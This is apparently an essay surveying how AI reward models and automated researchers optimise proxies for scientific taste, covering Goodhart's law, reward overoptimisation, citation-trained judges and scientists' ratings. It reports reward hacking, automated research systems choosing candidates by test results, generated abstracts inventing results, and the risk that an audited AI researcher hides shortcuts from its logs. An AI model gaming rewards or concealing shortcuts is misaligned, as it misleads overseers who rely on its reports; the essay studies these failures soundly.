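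In these examples, even heavy-tailed errors make optimisation useless rather than harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law and reserve the strong form for cases in which optimisation harms the true goal. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows such harm. A model produces outputs A and B 49% of the time each and C the remaining 2%. Their true worth is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their superficial appeal is 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. If the reward is 60% worth and 40% appeal, their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the model's ordinary output, the reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true worth, so it would pass most checks. But a policy that maximises the reward always produces C, and average worth falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

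### How far a reward model can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured this decline in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers for the proxies' scores, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

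They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, the usual measure of the drift D from the original model. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000.

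Selection by a noisy score always helps a little, so the simple regressional errors above can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline, and so most of β, mainly to extremal errors. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then reward answers far longer than any it was trained on. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising divergence had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

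They also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh judgements as the policy changes. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, so going from one stage to two would help as much as going from two to four. This prediction assumes the constants stay the same throughout, and retraining doesn't reduce regressional errors.

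Later work has confirmed that overoptimisation is common, but the shape of the curve now looks less universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model, so the problem doesn't depend on having an explicit score. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimising an imperfect proxy can lead to steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. Steady improvement is possible if, for example, the proxy overrates every idea by the same amount, because it still ranks them correctly.

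Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Their model resembles the example of the 1,000 ideas, because answers have normally distributed values and the policy uses comparisons to choose among them. When log M is the smaller quantity, increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million raises the theoretical gain by only about 40%. The formula also gives a rough limit on how far to optimise, because a policy that drifts much further than log M has used up the information in the comparisons and risks exploiting errors.

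In their experiments, the judge was again a model rather than people: a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable score, while M itself explained 57%. But log M explained 99.0%, so for that model the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

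A small drift can also do a lot of damage. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning with a proxy reward. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right, a loss of 43 percentage points. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test early in training, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged divergence was still below 0.01. Training logs can measure divergence in different ways, so this figure may not be comparable with Gao's, but the result is still a good reason not to treat low divergence as proof of safety.

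### Citations, impact factors and p-values

Scientists optimised proxies long before AI systems did. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and many journals have treated values below 0.05 as a sign of a discovery. In principle, this threshold gives a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated researchers who could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the data, adjust for gender, or leave out one of three conditions. Each option alone raised the false-positive rate to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

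In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies. While 97% of the original studies had reported a significant effect, only 36% of the replications found one, and the effects were about half as large on average. The example of the 1,000 ideas would predict a drop by half if value and noise varied equally. Luck and the flexible analysis that Simmons and colleagues simulated probably both contributed to the drop, but the replications can't show how much each did.

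Journals can raise their impact factors without publishing better work. In 2007 the editors of *Folia Phoniatrica et Logopaedica* protested against the use of impact factors by publishing an editorial that cited every article from their previous two years. The journal's impact factor rose from 0.66 to 1.44. Other editors have sought citations less openly. *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (Wilhite and Fong, 2012) reports a survey in which about a fifth of respondents said that an editor had pressed them to add citations to the editor's journal without pointing to any gap in the paper.

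From 2011, Italian regulations tied academic careers to bibliometric indicators. In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) found that the share of Italy's citations coming from within the country then rose until it was the highest among the large research nations they studied. They think the most likely explanation is strategic self-citation and citation clubs, although a comparison between countries can't prove it. A model that learns taste from citations will learn from counts that people had reasons to inflate.

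In all these cases, people could still tell the measure from the goal. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can lose that distinction. They start with rich and subtle values, enter an environment that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and let those versions take over their reasoning. A researcher might begin by wanting to understand something and end up wanting citations. That researcher would have no reason to stop pursuing citations, unlike someone gaming a metric, who still has another goal and may stop when the incentive changes.

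Nguyen thinks metrics have this power because they are clear, easy to justify to others and easy to compare. The best argument for metrics is that large institutions need such comparisons. The drawback is that people stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience. A lab that adopts a reward model's score as its definition of a good idea could lose the independent judgement it needs to notice when the model is wrong.

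### Automated researchers and their metrics

Luo and colleagues audited two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Such systems produce several candidate experiments and select the most promising. In machine learning, developers normally fit a method on a training set, choose between versions on a validation set, and use the test set only once, at the end. If they choose by test results instead, they select partly for luck and can no longer use those results as an independent check.

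To see what the selection depended on, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects, each with five candidates that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored the test set would still have chosen the same candidates. The table gives the share of 200 trials in which each system chose the candidate with the best training and validation results, and the share in which it chose the one with the worst.

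| | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst candidate | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The 49% figure shows that test results had a large influence on the choice, but it doesn't estimate how often the system picks a bad candidate in practice, because real results seldom conflict this badly. The harm depends on the number of candidates. If all the methods are 80% accurate and make independent errors on a test set of 10,000 items, the best of five will look about half a percentage point better than it is. The best of 1,000 will look 1.3 points better, which could easily be mistaken for progress.

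The audit found other problems, but no consistent attempt to make results look good. The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time when it could see the best previous results, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported only favourable metrics.

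Optimising a metric can also narrow what a system investigates. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), research loops run by language models tend to drift towards small improvements in whatever metric they optimise and stop testing the hypotheses that motivated the experiments. The project studied how well navigation policies for simulated four-legged robots generalise, and made three changes to the loop. Each experiment has a card that records the prediction alongside the outcome and can't be altered later, so the system can't reinterpret a failed hypothesis as a success. Specialised subagents do only mechanical work. Only a separate component, which stores the user's research taste as a graph of linked concepts, may make subjective judgements.

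The loop found a bottleneck that the researchers had overlooked, revived an approach they had dropped, and refuted one of its own hypotheses. These results changed the project's direction, which would be unlikely with a loop that only refines its metric. Establishing how much each change to the loop helped would require a comparison with the same loop without the changes.

The essay *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised* argues that automated laboratories may also discard the anomalies that lead to new fields, because their software filters out noise and outliers. The essay offers no measurements to support this, and human researchers can discard odd results just as easily. But an automated lab could apply the same filter to every experiment, and nobody would see what it removed.

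One safeguard is to check a system's logs and code as well as its finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect flaws in the systems' projects. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* also includes checks for reward hacking, which means raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

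Records stay informative only if training doesn't reward the model for making them look clean. If developers trained an automated researcher to produce logs that pass an audit, it could learn to keep taking shortcuts and leave them out of the logs.

### Is the problem the single number or the proxy?

Adding rewards together can cause harm even if each one measures something worthwhile. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A wrong answer with the right format and length received two of the three possible points. The model learned format and length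 first because they were easier, and once most of its answers were short, correctly formatted and wrong, it had few correct ones to learn from.

The problem here was adding the rewards together, which lets one make up for another. The proxy was not the cause, because software could check the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same weakness in rubrics (written lists of criteria), where an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the points by meeting easy ones. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that a common training method concentrates on whichever reward varies most. In one case, the model made its translations more readable but neglected their consistency with the original.

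Yuan and colleagues address this by changing the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. For one model, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 56% before training, 38% after training with fixed weights and 61% after training with changing weights. The policy still received a single number for each answer, so correcting even this failure did not require abandoning scalar rewards.

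Optimising several proxies can still do harm, whereas maximising a single number would do none if it ranked ideas exactly by their true value. Suppose a lab keeps separate scores for novelty, soundness, importance and cost, each with an error as large as the real variation. The idea with the highest novelty score out of 1,000 has a score of 4.6 and a true novelty of 2.3, as before. Because no other idea scores higher on novelty, it also belongs to the Pareto front, the set of ideas that no other idea beats on one criterion without losing on another. The same applies to the top-scoring idea on each of the other criteria, so keeping the scores apart gives an overrated idea four ways to reach the shortlist. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise note that using multiple metrics leads to similar dynamics.

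In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria, or rubric. They compared the checker's verdicts with those of three stronger models. When the checker was weak, the stronger models unanimously rejected many of the criteria it had newly marked as met. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

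But a better checker didn't solve the problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong checker, judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for errors and other things it should avoid.

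These rewards were also summed, so the experiment doesn't test a policy that receives each score separately. However, separate scores would not have revealed much of the damage. The share of "contain" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell only from 51.6% to 49.6%. In Yuan's experiment, though, anyone watching the three rewards separately would have seen accuracy collapse. Separate scores can expose a bad trade-off between the things a lab measures, but they help little with what it doesn't measure. The proxy is therefore the more serious problem, and using a single number adds to it by hiding trade-offs.

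More scores can still help if they measure the same quality independently. If four readers score each of the 1,000 ideas and their errors are unrelated, averaging cuts the variance of the error to a quarter and raises the winner's expected value from 2.3 to 2.9, compared with 3.2 for the true best idea. If all four make the same errors, the winner's expected value stays at 2.3. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a language model's score as the sum of true quality, random noise and a bias, for example towards long answers. Averaging over more judges reduces the noise, but if they all overrate long proposals, a policy can still raise its score by writing longer ones.

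## Can a model learn taste from citations?

A reward model needs many judgements to learn from, and experienced researchers have little time to supply them. Citations are a readily available alternative, because scientists have already made billions of them. In a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, Tong and colleagues convert citation counts into pairwise preferences between papers and train a model, Scientific Judge, to predict those preferences. Its predictions then serve as the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas.

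### Training the judge

The team started with 2.1 million papers posted to the public repository arXiv up to the end of 2024. Raw citation counts favour older papers and busier fields, so they paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 80 would not. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

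The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. Its training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. For each pair of papers, the model writes eight answers, and each earns a reward of 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. An answer's advantage is the distance between its reward and the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

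Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, and it pushes hardest towards right answers when they are rare. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair. The group average replaces the second model that some other methods train to predict the expected reward.

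Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, the judge doesn't score each paper individually, so it could prefer paper A to B, B to C and C to A.

### How well it predicts citations

The main test uses 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half the higher count. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and must be right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score 0%. This explains why the smallest untrained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3%. Training raised its score to 61.9%, but part of that gain probably came from learning to give the same answer in both orders.

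The best judge, which has 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The difference, 11 pairs in 1,000, could easily be luck. GPT-5.4 scored higher in computer science (87.5% to 83.5%) and lower in mathematics and physics. A fairly small open model can therefore match a leading general model at this task, though GPT-5.4 had no special training on citations.

In the March 2026 version, Tong and colleagues had 696,758 training pairs, and their best judge scored 80.6%, about five points above its closest rival, Gemini 3 Pro, at 75.7%. That lead has since shrunk to one point, though the rivals are different and the test pairs also seem to have changed. The judge's untrained base model scored 66.3% in March and scores 69.7% now.

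Several further tests check whether the judgement carries over to other papers and other measures of success. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Pairs | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |
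| Peer-review scores | 611 | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |

The gain in biology is small, at nine pairs for the larger model. The review scores come from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the test uses only papers in the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. The median gap between the two papers in a pair is 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In one pair, a theoretical analysis of neural networks is rated 10, and a paper on building a sentiment dictionary for Amharic is rated 0. Most submissions a conference must choose between have much closer ratings.

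The team also trained judges on computer science papers alone. This raised the 30B model's accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training on all fields raised it to 81.2%. Some of what the model learned evidently applies across fields, but it is harder to say how much, because the computer science data made up only a tenth of the full set.

The reputation of authors and universities, and broad topic, can't explain most of the trained judges' improvement over their base models. Tong and colleagues tested the judges on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and on another 245 in which the abstracts were close in topic. The trained judges still beat their base models by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

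### Foresight or hindsight?

Many of the test papers are old enough that a language model could have read about their later success. In a correct answer about a particle physics paper from 2010, the judge wrote that the paper's method "has become a standard tool". In another, about a software library, it stated the library's Google Scholar citation count.

Research on memorisation gives mixed evidence about how much this matters. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model recalled the details of highly cited papers much more accurately than those of obscure ones, with a shift towards recall at around 90 citations. But in *LLM-Metrics* (2026), how well 17 models remembered a paper correlated only weakly (0.15) with its citations. The link was stronger for papers from 2024, which had hardly any citations when the models were trained. Remembered citation counts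 are therefore unlikely to explain the judge's accuracy, though general knowledge of which methods caught on might explain some of it.

The papers from 2025 provide a better test. In 194 pairs, both papers appeared after the judge's base model was released, so they can't have been in its training data. Training the 30B model as a judge still raised its accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%. This is the best evidence that the judge can predict something about the future. Its accuracy may be slightly inflated, because its training labels seem to date from December 2025. If so, they include citations made while the test papers were coming out, which would show which topics were in fashion that year.

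A more basic difficulty is that authors write abstracts after they know the results. The judge correctly predicted that a report on Kimi k1.5, a language model, would receive more citations than a paper on formal verification. Its reasons included Kimi matching OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, which nobody could have known when deciding whether to start the project.

### With the results removed

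*TastyBench* tested models without this information. Its 38 papers, from early 2024, all proposed ways to improve the mathematics, coding or reasoning of language models through reinforcement learning. The measure of success was citation velocity, the slope b of a straight line fitted to a paper's citations over its first 15 months:

citations(t) = a + bt

A language model summarized the core idea of each abstract in a paragraph, leaving out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the ideas in pairs, and the Elo system, which rates chess players from their wins and losses, turned these comparisons into a ranking.

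All three models did poorly, even when asked directly which paper would gain citations faster. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. When Gemini read the full introductions and methods sections, which often reveal something about the results, its ranking correlated at 0.525 with the true one. The team concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste, but declined to call them worse than people because it had not tested any people.

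These results don't contradict GPT-5.4's 81.6%, because the tasks are so different. Every TastyBench paper had at least 20 citations and covered the same narrow topic, so many of the comparisons were close. In Tong's test pairs, one paper has at least twice as many citations as the other, and the abstracts include the results.

A later benchmark, *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), falls between the two. It reduces recent papers to anonymous idea cards with a title, question, motivation, method and experiment plan. Its citation test pairs papers on very similar topics that appeared within three months of each other. The preferred paper in each pair has at least 30 citations and is gaining them at least twice as fast as the other. Other pairs come from conference reviews and from the preferences of two experts, who compared human ideas with ideas from language models, and ideas from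 different models with each other. Guessing scores 50% on every test.

| | Citations | Reviews | Human or model idea | Two model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge | 60.6% | 51.6% | 20.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.5, no special training | 58.8% | 58.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| IdeaReward (best version on citations) | 72.4% | 67.8% | 98.0% | 94.0% |

Scientific Judge predicted citations better than any of the other 22 existing systems in the study, so its training helped somewhat here. But it scored only 60.6%, compared with 83.1% on papers from 2025 under a stricter scoring rule. Xin's test removed the results and also matched the topics more closely, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed to the drop. The judge did even worse on reviews, where its success with extreme scores did not carry over to accepted and rejected papers whose average scores might differ by as little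 as half a point.

IdeaReward shows that research plans contain usable information about later citations. It is a Bradley–Terry reward model with about 8 billion parameters, trained on only 19,670 pairs from reviews, citations and artificial comparisons. Some of its training pairs compare a human idea with a model's, so its 98% score on such comparisons may come partly from recognising who wrote the text.

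The 20% is the most worrying figure for anyone who wants to use Scientific Judge as a reward. The judge disagreed with the experts on 40 of 50 pairs. Xin and colleagues attribute similar scores from general reward models to a strong bias towards text written by language models, and a generator trained on the judge's verdicts produces only that kind of text.

Other researchers have nevertheless begun to use the judge to measure progress. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used the judge's 30B version to compare generated proposals with reconstructions of proposals funded by the US National Science Foundation, and reported how often the judge predicted more citations for the generated one. A model probably wrote the reconstructions too, and if so, these comparisons resemble the ones on which the judge scored 52%.

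### Training the generator

Scientific Thinker receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. There is no correct answer to check, so its reward comes from a tournament. For each paper, the model writes a group of G ideas, and Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea i is its win rate:

rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ s(i, j), summed over all other ideas j

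where s(i, j) is 1 if i beats j and 0 if it loses. Tong and colleagues use groups of eight, which need 28 comparisons. A group of four needs only six, which might turn out as follows.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | – | Win | Loss | Win | 0.67 |
| Idea B | Loss | – | Win | Win | 0.67 |
| Idea C | Win | Loss | – | Win | 0.67 |
| Idea D | Loss | Loss | Loss | – | 0 |

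The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the GRPO formula gives A, B and C an advantage of +0.58 and D an advantage of −1.73. Training moves the policy away from ideas like D and reinforces the other three equally. A, B and C beat each other in a circle, which no fixed scores could reproduce, but the circle doesn't show up in the rewards because their win rates are equal.

Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group of eight ideas is always 0.5, whether the ideas are brilliant or worthless. The team therefore needed a separate evaluation to tell whether the ideas were improving during training.

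For that evaluation, the trained model and its base model each proposed one idea for each of 200 papers. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea would receive more citations. The trained 30B model won 81.5% of these comparisons, and 83.0% on papers published after those in its training set. It also won 54.2% of comparisons against the three voting models' own ideas, up from 30.3% before training, though it lost to Gemini more often than it won.

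Most of this improvement did not depend on citation data. When the team used a 4B model with no citation training as the tournament judge, the generator still won 73.0% of its contests against the base model. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points on the later papers. The rest of the improvement came from optimising ideas towards what a general language model predicted would be cited.

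### What the generator's wins are worth

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. They defend the voting panel by noting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but the abstracts of those papers describe real results. In one example from Tong and colleagues' paper, the generator proposes a new way to train reasoning models, and its abstract reports improved performance in mathematics, coding and science from experiments that never took place. The base model also invents results, so neither side has an automatic advantage, but a policy can win more often by inventing better ones.

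The tournament judge and the voters also received the same prompt, which asked them to predict citations. If language models share a bias toward certain kinds of proposal, the generator can learn to exploit it, and the voters will favor the resulting proposals. In the example above, Gemini preferred the trained model's idea partly because it was "better-branded".

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, found evidence of such a weakness. They had a language model rewrite 600 research ideas, changing either the style or the substance. Some versions added grand claims or stressed the idea's novelty, while others removed supporting detail or introduced a logical flaw. LLM judges gave the version with better substance a higher score only 50.4% of the time. They scored a plainly written strong idea above a persuasively written weak one 55.4% of the time. These judges scored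 ideas one by one, and ties counted as failures, so a judge that compares two ideas directly may do better. Adding a module that identified the style and warned the judge about it raised the two figures to 75.9% and 89.9%, which suggests that the problem can be partly corrected.

Better prompts can't give a judge evidence that the text doesn't contain. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that a judge who sees only the final text can't tell whether anyone checked its claims against the literature, and so may rate an idea higher because the text conceals how much it borrows from earlier work. The 81.5% is good evidence that the training changed the ideas in a way that language models prefer, but no one has tested whether the new ideas would make better research.

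### A community's verdict or its popularity?

The philosophical case for citations rests on David Hume's appeal to the joint verdict of qualified judges. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume accepted that people's tastes differ but denied that all judgements of art are equally good. He trusted critics with sound sense, long practice, wide experience of comparing works and freedom from prejudice. Tong and colleagues find the scientific counterpart to this verdict in how researchers reuse and extend one another's work. They also draw on Immanuel Kant's idea of taste as a shared sense, in which one considers how others might judge.

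A model could plausibly learn some taste from citations. The people who cite a paper usually know its field, and a judgement shared by hundreds of them should be less idiosyncratic than one expert's opinion. Citations also come close to Kuhn's criterion of fruitfulness, since they record what later work drew on. Other physicists cited the 2010 particle physics method because they found it useful.

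But Hume set conditions for his critics that nobody sets for people who cite papers. Researchers cite papers to credit a tool, to criticise a result or because everyone else does, and some do it to inflate citation counts. In one of Tong's examples, the judge had to choose between a report on Google's Gemini 2.5 and a new tool for extracting information from documents. It chose the Gemini report, partly for its "brand power", and that report did have more citations. In another, it preferred a paper with a new benchmark and a new method to an overview of YOLOv11, the latest in a popular series of image-recognition systems. The overview had more citations, so the answer counted as an error, though many researchers would say it showed better taste than a ranking by citations.

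The transfer tests can support either interpretation, and the judge could easily have learned about both quality and popularity. Its better prediction of review scores suggests that it learned something about quality, because reviewers form their opinions before the citations arrive. If it had learned about popularity, we would expect it to predict online attention better, which it also did. The team notes that the attention score doesn't measure scientific quality.

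Popularity may be an especially poor guide in large fields. According to Physics Today's *When we could be diving for pearls* (2022), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations and concluded that researchers find it harder to recognise new ideas as the number of papers in a field grows. Many of the generator's starting papers come from machine learning, which is now a very large field.

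Hume thought lasting admiration was the best sign of a great work, and Tong's formal definition of impact covers a paper's whole future, but the labels count only the citations received so far. Suppose paper A receives 20 citations a year for three years and then none, while paper B receives five a year for three years and 15 a year after that. After three years, A leads by 60 to 15, a gap large enough even for the strict test set, and training rewards the judge for choosing A. B catches up after six years and has 270 citations after twenty. The team lists such papers as a limitation and suggests modelling how citations develop over time. That could help with patterns that recur, but a great paper that is neglected at first may have the same early record as a weak one.

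The judge writes several paragraphs about each pair, but the tournament keeps only the letter A or B. The generator would therefore receive a single number even if the judge predicted citations perfectly. Tong and colleagues leave feasibility, distinctiveness and diversity to future work.

A community's verdict also hides disagreement among its members. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare proposals. To predict each person's choices, they adjusted a general judge using 15 of that person's comparisons. Starting from Scientific Judge gave a score of 0.644, against 0.693 for their own general model, although with ten test pairs per person the difference could be noise. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so a judge that gives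 everyone the same verdict must be wrong about one of them on those pairs.

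## Can a model learn taste from scientists' own judgements?

Citations arrive years after the decision to pursue an idea, and authors give them for many reasons. Asking scientists to judge ideas is a more direct way to learn what they value. They can judge ideas that nobody has tried yet, and a developer can ask about novelty and feasibility separately. But scientists' time is expensive, and they disagree with each other, so the developer has to decide how to handle conflicting answers in training.

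### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own puzzles

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the research puzzle from each paper, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses, and 26 language models then proposed hypotheses of their own. The team invited 112,101 authors to judge five of these hypotheses, all about the puzzle in their own paper. 6,749 authors took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, the scientist rated one hypothesis on nine-point scales for how novel it is, how feasible it is to test, how likely it is to be true, and how willing they would be to pursue it.

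The team used regression to estimate what makes a scientist more willing to pursue one hypothesis than another. With the other factors held constant, an extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. By these figures, scientists would be slightly less willing to pursue a hypothesis that scored four points higher for novelty but two points lower for probability. Biologists and medical researchers gave probability more weight than social scientists did, perhaps because failed experiments cost them more.

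Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. The coefficient for similarity, 1.28, is much larger than the others but not directly comparable with them, because similarity has a maximum of 1 while the ratings go up to 9. A rise of 0.1 in similarity adds 0.13 points of willingness, about as much as one extra point for novelty. Highly cited scientists rated the hypotheses' quality no lower but were slightly less willing to pursue any of them, with a difference of about 0.16 points between the least and the most cited. All the factors together explain only about 40% of the variation in willingness.

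Bao and colleagues gave the same instructions to three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. None of the judges' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. Gemini also rated the models' hypotheses higher for novelty than the authors' own, with averages of 6.67 and 4.36, a preference the scientists' ratings don't support. All three judges date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

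### A reward model trained on the ratings

The team then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to predict the scientists' preferences. It gives each hypothesis three scores, for novelty, feasibility and probability. In training, it compares two hypotheses that the same scientist rated, so it makes no difference whether that scientist is generous or harsh. The loss for each criterion is

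−log σ(r(a) − r(b) − λm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here a is the higher-rated hypothesis, b is the other one, r is the model's score, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap counts. With λ = 0, this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A positive λ trains the model to score the two hypotheses further apart when the scientist rated them further apart, which uses information that a record of winners alone doesn't include. The best value of λ was 1 in biology and the social sciences but 0 in medicine, where the extra term didn't help.

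The table compares a general model, trained on all four fields, with models each trained on one field. Each cell gives the share of new pairs on which the general model agreed with the scientist, followed by the share for the single-field model. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63%, 69% | 57%, 62% | 64%, 67% |
| Social sciences | 63%, 64% | 62%, 62% | 64%, 67% |
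| Medicine | 62%, 67% | 66%, 60% | 68%, 66% |
| Chemistry | 63%, 60% | 59%, 48% | 68%, 62% |

The biology model beat the general one on every criterion, even though it learned from fewer examples. This is reasonable evidence that biologists' judgements are distinctive in some way, though the team did not test the biology model on other fields. The general model did better in chemistry, which made up only 3% of the preprints.

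Bao and colleagues report that their models improve on the strongest existing ones by up to 27%, or 14 percentage points on average. Those existing models scored each hypothesis separately. When the o4-mini judge compared two hypotheses directly, it was right about 59% of the time on feasibility and 61% on the other two criteria, so the biology model led it by roughly three to eight points. But the LLM judges' answers to direct questions changed when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

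The models also beat a human benchmark of 61%, which is how often two reviewers ranked a pair of submissions the same way in data from 46 conferences. This doesn't show that the models are better judges than reviewers, because the tasks were different. The model was predicting one particular scientist's ratings from a prompt that contained that scientist's own hypotheses, while the reviewers were judging whole papers without trying to predict anyone's opinion.

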